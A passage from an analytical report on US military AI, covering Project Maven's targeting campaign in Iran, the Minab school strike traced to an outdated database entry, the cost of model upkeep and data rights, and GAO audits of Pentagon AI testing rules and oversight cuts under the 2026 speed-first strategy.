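| First 29 days | More than 11,000 | About 380 |
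| All 38 days | 13,000 | About 340 |

These numbers are consistent with each other and with an independent estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, which Al-Monitor (2026) attributes to CSIS. There is no particular reason to doubt the scale of the campaign. A larger figure of 5,000 targets a day also circulates, but it is a different measure. An opinion piece in Rudaw, citing The Washington Post, describes it as the rate at which Maven can process targets, up from fewer than 100 before AI was added.

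Maven's part in each of the 13,000 strikes is less clear. US officials said it identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). But many of the targets were headquarters, missile sites and other fixed installations that American intelligence could have listed years before. For those, Maven may have only ranked a target already on a list or matched it to an aircraft, without detecting anything in an image. The total does not separate these strikes from strikes on vehicles that a detector found in drone video.

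No one can calculate an error rate from the total either. It would be 13,000 whether 1 per cent of the targets (130) or 10 per cent (1,300) were not valid military targets. Multiplying the total by Maven's score of about 60 per cent from the 2024 tests would not help, because that score concerned objects in images, and people and other intelligence sources also influenced which targets the military struck.

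Some of the published figures measure use of the software. Breaking Defense reports that use on classified networks rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next and that peak daily use of language models rose by 4,425 per cent, to about 20 billion tokens. Heavy use during a war suggests that staffs found the software helpful, or that their commanders expected them to use it. Al-Monitor reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Stanley said that his office tests its algorithms diligently and that he wants people and machines to check each other's work.

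Maven appears to speed up targeting. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. A smaller, faster staff can strike a missile launcher before it moves. CSIS also says that Maven can speed up decisions without lowering the quality of judgement, but a comparison of staff sizes cannot establish that. The Pentagon would have to check a random sample of the 13,000 targets afterwards. If it checked 300 and all were valid, the invalid share would be below about 1 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for the dummy mines.

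### An outdated record in Minab

One target on the first day was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not released its report on the strike, so most public information about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials speaking to news organisations.

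The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. The New York Times (2026) found that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that later images showed a sports field and brightly painted walls. The target information that Central Command received from the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the school as a military site.

An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN's sources, reports that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them to save time.

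This differs from model drift, for which the usual remedy is retraining. At Minab the error was in a database entry, which retraining the models in Maven would not have corrected. Matviyuk thinks planners almost certainly sent the missile to coordinates from that entry. If so, the strike could have happened without any detector misclassifying the building.

Investigators could separate the two causes by running Maven's detectors on recent images of the school, then correcting the database entry and rerunning the planning software. If the detectors don't label the school a military site and correcting the entry removes it from the target list, the database was at fault. If a detector labels the playground a military site even in recent images, the model itself is faulty.

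Old records are also much easier to find than drift, which requires statistical tests and labelled samples to detect. Each entry can carry the date when someone last checked it, so a single search would list every target that nobody had reviewed for five years. If 200 of 1,000 targets were on that list and an analyst needed half an hour to compare each one with recent satellite images, the work would take 100 hours, or one long day for about ten people.

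The software contributed to the error, even if it worked as designed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who held people responsible, but Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon inquiry also blamed excessive reliance on AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir says identifying such problems is not its responsibility, and people familiar with the contracts said the government is responsible for the quality of the data it supplies.

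These accounts are compatible. Staff who believe the software checks the age of its records will check fewer themselves, so an old entry becomes more dangerous even though the software has not malfunctioned. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven also shortened some target preparation from hours to minutes. That left less time to discover the misunderstanding.

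After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it said it had already found some anomalies. Its value depends on how many bad entries it misses and how many good ones it flags. It also cannot find a contradiction if the correct information is in a system that Maven does not read.

The Pentagon may also have missed a chance to learn from the strike. KEYT reported that by early July the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the final and most thorough stage of the damage assessment, which the agency almost always carries out. Such assessments are among the few sources of reliable labels in a war.

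### What upkeep costs

The staff who keep a model current can use only the data, money and permissions that the contract gives them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies, including four by the Defense Department, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements. GAO chose the purchases to cover a range of cases, so they do not show how common a problem is. Much of the evidence comes from interviews, although officials have little to gain by inventing mistakes in their own programmes.

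The Maven programme in GAO's sample is the one run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Agency officials said that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliverables that their software development method depended on. A vendor can deliver a poor update without breaching a contract that does not state how many vehicles a detector must find, or in what conditions.

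The officials are now adding metrics and performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger purchases. Starting without requirements may have been reasonable in 2017, when nobody knew what such software could do. It became a problem later, when the programme depended on regular updates and could not use its contracts to demand good ones.

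Officials from the Army's Project Linchpin, which is building shared infrastructure for AI and buying test services, said that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the infrastructure that supports it afterwards. These buyers are used to buying hardware and find it hard to predict what cloud services and computing power will cost in future years. The officials added that the traditional five years of development followed by maintenance does not suit AI, because development never really stops.

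A buyer who compares only training costs can choose the more expensive model. Suppose model A costs $2 million to train and $3 million a year to maintain, which covers storing its data, labeling new images and retesting it. Model B costs $5 million to train and $1 million a year to maintain. A is cheaper to train, but after five years it has cost $17 million and B has cost $10 million.

Licences can make AI systems expensive to keep in service. Companies proposed charging around $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI that would help crews of the Army's XM30 infantry fighting vehicle find targets. The Army calculated that this would come to more than $500 million a year, which implies a fleet of nearly 1,700 vehicles, and rejected the offer. It is now looking for cheaper ways to license the software.

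A per-vehicle fee poorly reflects the cost of upkeep, because developers can install the same retrained model on ten vehicles or a thousand. If labelling, retraining and testing for the whole fleet cost $50 million a year, that would be about $30,000 per vehicle, a tenth of the price on offer. The rest might pay for earlier development, support in the field or profit. A company that spent its own money on the software has to recover it, but the Army would pay the fee for as long as it kept the vehicles.

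Civilian cases in GAO's review show how a contract can block maintenance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy an AI tool for disaster planning because a new one would have taken too long. The existing contract's terms did not let FEMA require the vendor to test the tool after the award. FEMA officials expected another tool, which assessed disaster damage in aerial images, to be less accurate in regions unlike the training data. They did not document the accuracy problems they had discussed with the vendor, so colleagues elsewhere could not learn from them. FEMA has since retired both tools.

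### Who is able to retrain a model

Retraining requires labelled data, the model's parameters, the training software, enough computing power and permission to use all of them. Permission to use the data depends on data rights, the contract terms that determine who may use, copy, change and share it. An army can own a drone and still lack the right to train a model on its footage. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with vendors do not secure that right.

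| What the army holds, with the right to use it | What it can do if the vendor leaves |
|---|---|
| The model's answers only | Keep a record of past results |
| Its own labelled test images | Also measure whether a replacement is better or worse |
| Its own labelled training data | Also pay another company to train a replacement |
| Training data, model parameters and training software | Also retrain the existing model, if it has the staff and computers |

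Some officials told GAO that the government should prioritise owning data over acquiring algorithms. This makes sense for a vehicle detector, because several companies could train a new model if they had 30,000 labelled images of the right vehicles, but none could easily recreate those images after that stage of the war had passed. The geospatial agency's Maven officials held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers, and still wanted more training on the subject afterwards.

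Owning the code does not help much without people who can work on it. Officials at all the agencies GAO studied said they had too little access to data scientists and software engineers. Some who manage the most advanced systems also said the quality of a vendor's service affects results more than the quality of its algorithm. A vendor with 50 engineers may correct a model in a week, while an army that owns the code but employs two engineers takes months. The AMMO arrangement is a compromise in which the Navy's developers work on the models but depend on Domino for the platform. If Domino left, the Navy would have to rebuild the system that delivers models from its developers to its vehicles, but it would still have people who understand the models.

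Language models make an army more dependent on its supplier, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI rarely hand over the parameters of their best models. The army can change the instructions and documents it gives the model, but has to rely on the company for deeper corrections. Until 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model of this kind available to Maven on classified networks. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor". When the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the terms of use, Michael could not simply switch to another model, because connecting one to a classified system takes a lot of work.

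Maven had already lost one supplier in 2018, when Google, an early partner, withdrew after its employees protested. Palantir took over as the main company. Both losses had political causes, and a programme cannot foresee such losses by monitoring the model's accuracy.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies authorised to supply advanced models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks. This makes it easier to replace a vendor but requires more testing. If each company releases a new version every three months, the Pentagon has 32 versions a year to assess. At 20,000 answers per version, as in the earlier comparison of two language models, it would have to grade 640,000 answers a year.

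An army that cannot retrain a rented model can still write its own test for it. If it keeps the questions and correct answers hidden from vendors, it can use the same test to decide whether an update is safe to install and whether a competitor's model could replace the current one. It would have to change some of the questions regularly, since they go out of date as the war develops and a vendor may eventually learn them from the army's queries.

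## What the rules require and what auditors found

An army can write a good test for an AI system and still skip it when a deadline is close. Written rules are supposed to prevent that, but only some are binding. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit of Pentagon test policy, distinguishes policy, which programmes must follow, from guidance, which is generally optional.

### Binding rules and optional advice

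The table lists the main American and British documents, with the year of the version it describes.

| Document | Who has to follow it | Attack | Drift and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons (2023) | Programmes for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | The weapon has to work against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures | After a change to the system, testers have to check that safety features still work |
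| DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational tests of AI (2024) | Programmes that go through operational testing | Tests against evasion, poisoning and attempts to extract information | Test data from outside the training conditions, and a maintenance plan that names the events that trigger a new test |
| Guidebook on developmental tests of AI (2025) | Nobody | Advice on robustness | Advice to keep test teams and facilities after fielding |
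| Responsible AI Toolkit (2023) | Nobody | Help with listing a project's risks | Help with planning how to monitor the system |
| JSP 936, on dependable AI in defence (2024) | The UK Ministry of Defence | AI has to be robust and secure | Regular review, especially when a system learns or moves to a new setting |

Directive 3000.09 clearly requires weapons to work against realistic countermeasures. A drone maker who tested only against uncovered tanks would not meet it, because protective nets are a realistic countermeasure. But the directive sets no failure rate or number of trials, so one programme might fly 30 missions against an opposing force that acts freely, while another programme might fly 300. The directive also applies only to weapons, so it does not cover Maven, which recommends targets to people, or the Navy's mine-recognition software. A drone that only follows a target picked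 by an operator counts as semi-autonomous. The testing rules still apply to it, but it does not need the special approval from senior officials that weapons with more autonomy need.

The manual on operational testing is more specific about machine learning. It is one of the rules under DoD Instruction 5000.98, which GAO treated as the current policy on operational testing in December 2025. A programme that skips evasion tests on a vehicle detector is breaking a rule. The manual does not yet cover generative AI, so a programme may not be breaking a rule if it puts a language model on a classified network without testing for prompt injection.

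The toolkit from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is voluntary, as is the guidebook on autonomous systems that the Pentagon added in September 2025. The toolkit's future may depend on who runs that office. A press release carried by Soldier Systems Daily (2026) introduces a Pentagon "Super Intelligence Office" that supports the Maven Smart System and promises that existing programmes will continue. This may be the digital and AI office under a new name, but the promise does not commit anyone to keeping a voluntary toolkit up to date.

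The first part of a British Joint Service Publication, such as JSP 936, contains orders and the second contains advice. JSP 936 puts into practice the ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. These principles address drift more directly than the American directive does, because they call for new checks when a system enters a new context, even if its software hasn't changed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025), a report by the senior officers responsible for this work, still referred to JSP 936. The audits described below are all American, so they cannot show how well British programmes follow JSP 936.

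The American rules may change. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an overhaul of weapons buying. According to GAO, his memo directs the department to reduce test oversight, streamline testing requirements and modernise test facilities. The overhaul could remove only duplicate paperwork, or it could remove some of the tests.

Even when rules are binding, someone has to check that programmes follow them. By law, the operational test office must approve the operational test plans of the largest weapon programmes. It can choose to oversee others, and it lists all the programmes it oversees. The manual still applies to programmes that are not on the list, but the service that wants the system also judges whether the testing was good enough.

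### Test policies that assume a finished product

The complaint that military testing suits aircraft better than software predates these rules. The National Academies applied it to AI in a 2023 study for the Air Force. That same year, the operational test office acknowledged in its strategy plan that testers needed updated guidance for AI-enabled systems. The manual followed in December 2024, so the study's criticism that rules were missing does not apply to it.

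GAO then examined the policies that govern testing of all weapons. Between August 2023 and December 2025, its auditors compared these policies with four practices they had found at leading companies, interviewed test officials, visited three military test organisations and read the plans of eight weapon programmes.

| Practice | Where Pentagon-wide test policy called for it | Use for a vehicle detector |
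|---|---|---|
| Involving testers early | Every type of programme for operational testers, but only some for developmental testers | Testers can ask for access to training data before the contract is signed |
| Testing repeatedly during development | Software programmes, and cybersecurity in all programmes | Each retrained version gets a test |
| Testing on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the system | Some software programmes, whose testers had to consider it | Testers can try snow in July |
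| Collecting feedback from users throughout | Urgent purchases | Crews can report the vehicles it misses |

The Pentagon buys weapons through several "pathways", each with its own rules. The policies for software and urgent needs came closest to the commercial practices. The policies for the two pathways that account for most weapons spending were the furthest from those practices. One of these pathways is for large programmes, and the other, the middle tier of acquisition, is for faster prototyping and fielding.

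The rules for a model could therefore depend on how it was bought. Suppose the Army buys a detector as a separate software programme and also gets the same detector inside a new armoured vehicle. The software programme needs a test strategy with repeated rounds of testing. The detector in the vehicle may come under the vehicle's pathway, where the general policy requires repeated rounds only for cybersecurity. The manual on AI should narrow this difference, since it calls for both programmes to specify what will trigger a new test.

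Officials from nearly half the programmes told GAO that they had not consulted testers when writing their acquisition strategy, the plan for buying and developing the system. This omission can take a long time to correct. Air Force testers said that getting models and data from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. A buyer who forgot to secure the training data for a detector could face a similar delay. Air Force officials also said that testers had traditionally withheld their findings until they signed the final report, which delayed repairs.

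Digital twins could help with drift in particular. Officials at the Army's test command said that simulations of their vehicle ranges let them run far more trials than a real range allows and test in weather they don't have that day. But simulated snow, for example, has to look like real snow to the sensor.

The audit has limits as evidence about AI. The programmes it describes in detail are a training jet, an upgrade to the F-22 fighter's sensors, an assault aircraft and an aircraft carrier. GAO also chose the standard itself and did not measure whether following the four practices produces weapons that cope better with attack or drift. The companies it learned from seldom have an enemy who studies their products to defeat them. The comparison with these companies is more convincing for drift and upkeep, because commercial products also have to keep working as conditions change.

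The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, agreed in part with five and rejected one. The Navy rejected the recommendation to require formal agreements on user feedback, arguing that its policy already tells programmes to work with fleet operators. GAO replied that this falls short of an agreement that sets out how users will give feedback throughout testing. The Navy and the Pentagon also objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO clarified that testing often reveals technical problems that already existed.

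Some of the disagreement was about who should act first. The Pentagon's test officials said they had no authority to include testers in purchase planning until the acquisition office changed its policy. The Navy wanted to wait for the department's new acquisition policy before changing its rules on digital models. Each position is reasonable, but together they can delay change for a long time. By August 2026 the department and the services had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the two congressional armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

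The drafts were more promising. A proposed revision of the developmental test policy would treat testing as a "campaign of learning" over a system's whole life. If the Pentagon adopts it, testers would have a stronger basis for demanding a new test after the terrain changes or the model is retrained.

### Cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the AI manual appeared, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its civilian staff and drop every function that was redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports what happened to the office's authorised civilian positions.

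| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office lost two-thirds of its positions within weeks and had recovered to about half the original number by January. Other accounts of the same review start from a higher figure. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 positions before the cut, 106 of them filled. The 37 positions missing from the table may have belonged to a unit that has no successor in it. By either count, the office ended up with half its former positions or fewer.

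*Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the office closed two directorates, including the one for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. That directorate is one candidate for the missing unit, and work on how to test AI would fit its remit. Other staff may have taken over that work, since the office also created a post of technical director.

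The recovery was also uneven, with the cyber team back to nine of its ten positions and the land warfare team at five of 19. The office therefore kept most of its capacity to look for intruders in a weapon's network, but lost far more of the staff who would oversee a trial of an armoured vehicle against nets and decoys. Staff also told GAO of gaps in electronic warfare, which covers jamming.

The number of programmes under oversight also fell. According to GAO, the list had 237 programmes in fiscal year 2021, 243 in 2022, 266 in 2023, 265 in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, been cancelled or merged with others. The office removed the rest because it decided that its oversight was no longer necessary.

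Ordinary turnover cannot fully explain why the list shrank in 2025, though. Programmes finish testing or get cancelled every year, yet the list did not shrink between 2021 and 2024, so the office must have been adding programmes about as fast as it dropped old ones. In 2025 it either dropped many more or added many fewer. It may still have had good reasons, because an oversight list can collect programmes that no longer need attention.

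The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaigning watchdog group, gives different figures. Its *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* reports a drop from 251 programmes to 152. The difference may arise because POGO counts only oversight of operational testing, while the full list also includes live-fire tests of how well weapons survive attack and destroy targets. The proportional drop is similar, at 39 per cent by POGO's count and 35 per cent by GAO's. Most programmes on the list, such as a new infantry rifle that POGO names, have nothing to do with AI.

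The remaining staff appear to have had more to do. The office went from about three programmes per position (265 programmes and 89 positions) to nearly four (173 programmes and 45 positions). If it started with 126 positions, the earlier figure was about two. These figures are rough, since some positions are administrative and a stealth bomber takes more work than a radio. They are consistent with what the office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO, which was that they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both.

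Hegseth's order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the department's raw test data. The office lost access to this data for about two months. It also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Losing old test data would be a particular problem for AI, because testers need it to check new versions of a model for regressions. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department should have its own store of test data.

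The middle tier of acquisition was a concern before the cuts. Military Times reports that Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these faster programmes, but that by February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110. Action officers feared that the services could use this pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The law does not explicitly place these programmes under the office, and GAO asked whether it should.

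GAO's evidence is strongest on staffing, where it checked the office's records and judged them reliable. The auditors also interviewed officials from the test office, the deputy secretary's office and the agency that handles the department's personnel matters from January to June 2026. The evidence on consequences is weaker because it comes largely from the remaining staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in a larger office. GAO concluded that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a weapon where this had happened. The review covered weapons in general, so it does not show how many AI systems lost oversight or whether their test results got worse.

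In his memo, Hegseth described the functions he wanted to cut as "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory" and said they slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes.

The best argument that the cuts need not make weapons less safe is that the services' test agencies, not the office, run the trials. If an Army agency tests a detector thoroughly, a second review by Pentagon officials may add meetings without finding another fault. A smaller office could then concentrate on the programmes where a mistake would kill the most people.

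This argument depends on the services' agencies being able and willing to report bad news. These agencies belong to the services that want the weapons, which is why Congress created an independent office in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons. The letter that Senator Warren's office published suggests that the services have been reducing their own test capacity too. It quotes a former Trump administration official who doubted that so few people could do everything the law requires of the independent office.

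Records of programmes from before 2025 could help show whether the cuts did harm. The Pentagon could count the serious faults that the office identified after a service agency had missed them or played them down. If there were hardly any, the cuts probably did little harm. The lawmakers asked the department for any study behind the cuts and for the calculation behind the projected savings. Congress had also ordered a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, due within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the department had not delivered it by May. By June the office was analysing its own workload, and the department had given only technical comments on GAO's draft.

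The public has also lost a way to check how major weapons perform in tests. The office's unclassified annual reports describe the results, but according to the letter, all of them had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress. Some results help an enemy, for example by revealing which camouflage defeats a detector, but the removed reports had already been public, so taking them down protects few secrets.

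### The October review of responsible AI

GAO's October 2026 review dealt directly with AI. "Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its work to make AI safe and trustworthy while adopting it faster. This work covers ethics, training and management as well as testing. A 2021 memo with six tenets set the goals, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts. According to Military Times, 29 were still incomplete by April 2026.

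That is 45 per cent of the plan after about four years. The figure is better evidence of slow progress on paperwork and organisation than of bad testing. It counts a minor training document the same as a method for monitoring models in the field, and it counts an almost finished effort as incomplete. A finished effort may have changed nothing in practice.

Staffing was a clearer problem. The division responsible for this work received approval for ten positions in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026. Its job is to support the teams that build AI, not to inspect every project, but three people can give little support to the 378 AI projects that the department had reported by then. If one person spent a week on each project, the three would need almost two and a half years to cover them all. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the digital and AI office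 was being reorganised.

The division also ran a council where different parts of the department could discuss problems. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department said they had problems during this gap that the council could have helped with. According to ExecutiveGov, one such problem is that parts of the department interpret the guidance differently. For example, one project might take "monitoring" to mean comparing images with a reference set every day, while another might take it to mean an annual meeting.

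To see how projects applied the tenets, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. Most had taken at least initial steps. KJZZ reports some of the other answers:

| Answer | Projects out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks of using the system in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

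The first answer may be reassuring, because a team that has identified risks has at least looked for them. The other four may have found none or may not have looked. The third answer is the most relevant to drift, but an official who does not know whether monitoring will happen has not said that it won't. Some of the projects were in early stages, perhaps before anyone had decided whether to monitor.

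Even a random sample of ten would be too small to show that 30 per cent of the Pentagon's 378 AI projects have no clear plan for monitoring. If three out of ten answers describe no clear plan, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, or 25 to 247 projects.

GAO did not choose the ten projects at random, so even that range does not apply. The chosen projects may differ from the rest. Famous projects, for example, may have larger teams and better plans, or may be under more pressure to hurry. Without an assumption about how the ten resemble the others, we can draw conclusions only about those ten. Three officials did not know and seven gave another answer, so across all 378 projects the number who did not know could be anything from 3 to 371. The 13 AI purchases in GAO's acquisition review have the same limitation.

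The ten cases still show that the department's guidelines do not guarantee that every project team has settled how to monitor its system, because GAO found three officials who did not know how theirs would be monitored. This is unsurprising, since a project could fall short of the tenets without breaking a binding rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo and are not a department instruction. Officials nevertheless understood them to be important.

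The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter with defined duties and a meeting schedule, and to deal with the staff shortage. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after GAO published the review. More significantly, GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations. These were to define which organisations are responsible for which AI work, and to set a deadline for identifying who belongs to the AI workforce.

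The review appeared in the same year as an AI strategy that puts speed first. GAO treats responsible AI as compatible with that strategy, reasoning that soldiers adopt a system sooner if they have good reason to trust it. This is plausible, but the ten cases cannot confirm it. To test this, GAO would have to compare how quickly units adopted well-tested and poorly tested systems, and how often they later stopped using each kind.

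The share of projects that lack monitoring would be much easier to find. The Pentagon already counts its AI projects, so it could ask each project team who monitors the system and when it was last retested. If the teams on 100 of the 378 projects named no one, the department would know how common the problem is and which teams to contact.

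## Policy documents and the dispute over speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's current AI strategy in a six-page memo on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). "Department of War" is the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and asked the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he gave no figure for either risk. Alignment usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.

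### What the January strategy orders

The best-known order concerns commercial models, such as those on GenAI.mil. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to set up a schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. The office must make deployment within 30 days possible, but the memo does not clearly require it to deploy every model by then, and it does not rule out testing. A vendor whose models take 60 days to reach users would still find it harder to win a contract, whatever the reason for the delay.

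A vehicle detector that a contractor builds for the Army has no public release, so the 30-day target does not apply to it. The memo's speed measures could still affect it. The digital and AI office must measure how quickly seven "pace-setting projects" deploy and update their systems, and report the results monthly to the deputy secretary and the undersecretary for research and engineering. It also ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez's official account of a speech Hegseth gave three days after the memo, quotes him as saying that the speed measures will become benchmarks for programmes across the department.

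The memo's other measures cover how much people use a system and how it affects their missions, and these will largely decide future funding. The memo does not call for a count of failures under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. A measure of mission impact could reflect such failures, but only if somebody discovers them. If a detector misses every tank under camouflage netting and nobody checks, its use and reported impact may both stay high.

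The memo also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the same undersecretary and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Its agenda includes testing, but the wording is ambiguous. Hegseth wants to "eliminate blockers to" data sharing, security authorizations, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring. He clearly wants more data sharing and hiring, so the phrase could mean removing whatever slows tests down, such as a shortage of test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing itself among the obstacles.

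*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a legal commentary, adopts the second reading. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the board to shorten the time for contracting, testing and authorization. That would be compatible with either reading, since a test can take less time because it is better organised or because it covers less.

Some of the strategy's other orders should make systems easier to maintain. Officials who refuse the digital and AI office's request for data must justify the refusal to the undersecretary within seven days. Programme managers must buy systems with documented interfaces, so that another company can replace a component, such as an outdated detector, without the original contractor's help. However, neither order by itself gives the government data rights that an existing contract withholds.

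### Memorandum 11 and the authorization act

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broader directive for the military and the intelligence agencies. It replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the new memorandum keeps the earlier one's language on human accountability but drops several layers of review before deployment.

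The memorandum has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the adoption pillar, agencies must make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". Under the assurance pillar, they must ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test it. Robustness here includes maintaining a level of performance, which the memorandum does not specify, outside the intended operating conditions, so a desert-trained detector that failed in snow would fall short.

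Several of the memorandum's deadlines concern testing. By 3 September, Hegseth had to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and White House officials had to plan for computing facilities and an AI test range, which depends on funding from Congress. By 3 October, Hegseth and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard test methods, including methods for keeping high-security systems in service. The memorandum calls for publishing these methods only where appropriate, so outsiders may never learn whether they cover camouflage or a change of season.

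The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help with maintenance, because a vendor's unannounced update can cause regressions that nobody thinks to look for.

In War on the Rocks, Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum requires new models to be deployed within a month. The memorandum's public text contains no such figure, though it provides for a classified annex. The 30-day target comes from the January strategy. A separate order in June created another 30-day period, for voluntary review, described in Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Companies may give government agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but the agencies cannot block a release. This review takes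 place before a model's public release, whereas the Pentagon's 30 days start afterwards.

Congress can limit the Barrier Removal Board by putting a requirement into law. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, contains several relevant sections, which Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, describes:

| Section | What it requires | Relevance |
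|---|---|---|
| 1513 | A Pentagon framework for AI security risks, including tampering with training data | Data poisoning |
| 1061 | Reports to Congress on waivers of Directive 3000.09, with reasons and expected duration | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| 6602 | Intelligence agencies have to track and evaluate how well their AI performs | Monitoring for drift |
| 6603 | Testing standards for publicly available models that intelligence agencies use | Language models |

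Section 6602 should cover the Maven programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which is an intelligence agency, but probably not the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. As Toh describes them, none of these sections requires a military programme to test a detector against evasion, check it for drift or measure how quickly someone can correct it. Such requirements come mostly from the department's own rules, so the board could apparently waive them.

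### Has the board waived any tests?

Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon spent 18 months removing non-statutory barriers to AI, which they consider overdue. But their account lists no individual waivers, and no other public account cited here names a test the board has waived. The board may have waived tests without announcing it, since the strategy does not require it to publish its decisions. Congress should hear about waivers of Directive 3000.09, but Toh describes no similar duty to report waivers of other testing rules.

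Programmes can also reduce testing without a waiver. Directive 3000.09 does not specify a number of trials, so a programme could run fewer and still comply. The manual on operational tests does not yet cover language models, the main subject of the 30-day target, so a team could skip prompt-injection tests without a waiver from the manual.

Orders to move faster do not always work. The strategy gave the seven pace-setting projects six months to hold their first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. The department had publicly launched one of them, Agent Network, in June, but that launch may not count as a demonstration. New models may also take longer than the 30-day target to reach users, which would give testers more time.

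### Which tests would shrink first

If a new deadline cuts a team's planned 60 days of tests to 30, the team will probably keep the tests of ordinary tasks, because it needs those to show that the system works at all. Tests for attack, drift and upkeep are easier to postpone, for the reasons in the table.

| Reason | What the evidence supports | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| They take time | Limiting the failure rate to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean trials, and a test in snow needs winter or a good simulation | Teams cut these trials before others |
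| They need scarce people and data | The operational test office wants more red teams, and armies struggle to get labelled images from the front | The shortage leads to weaker tests of a particular system |
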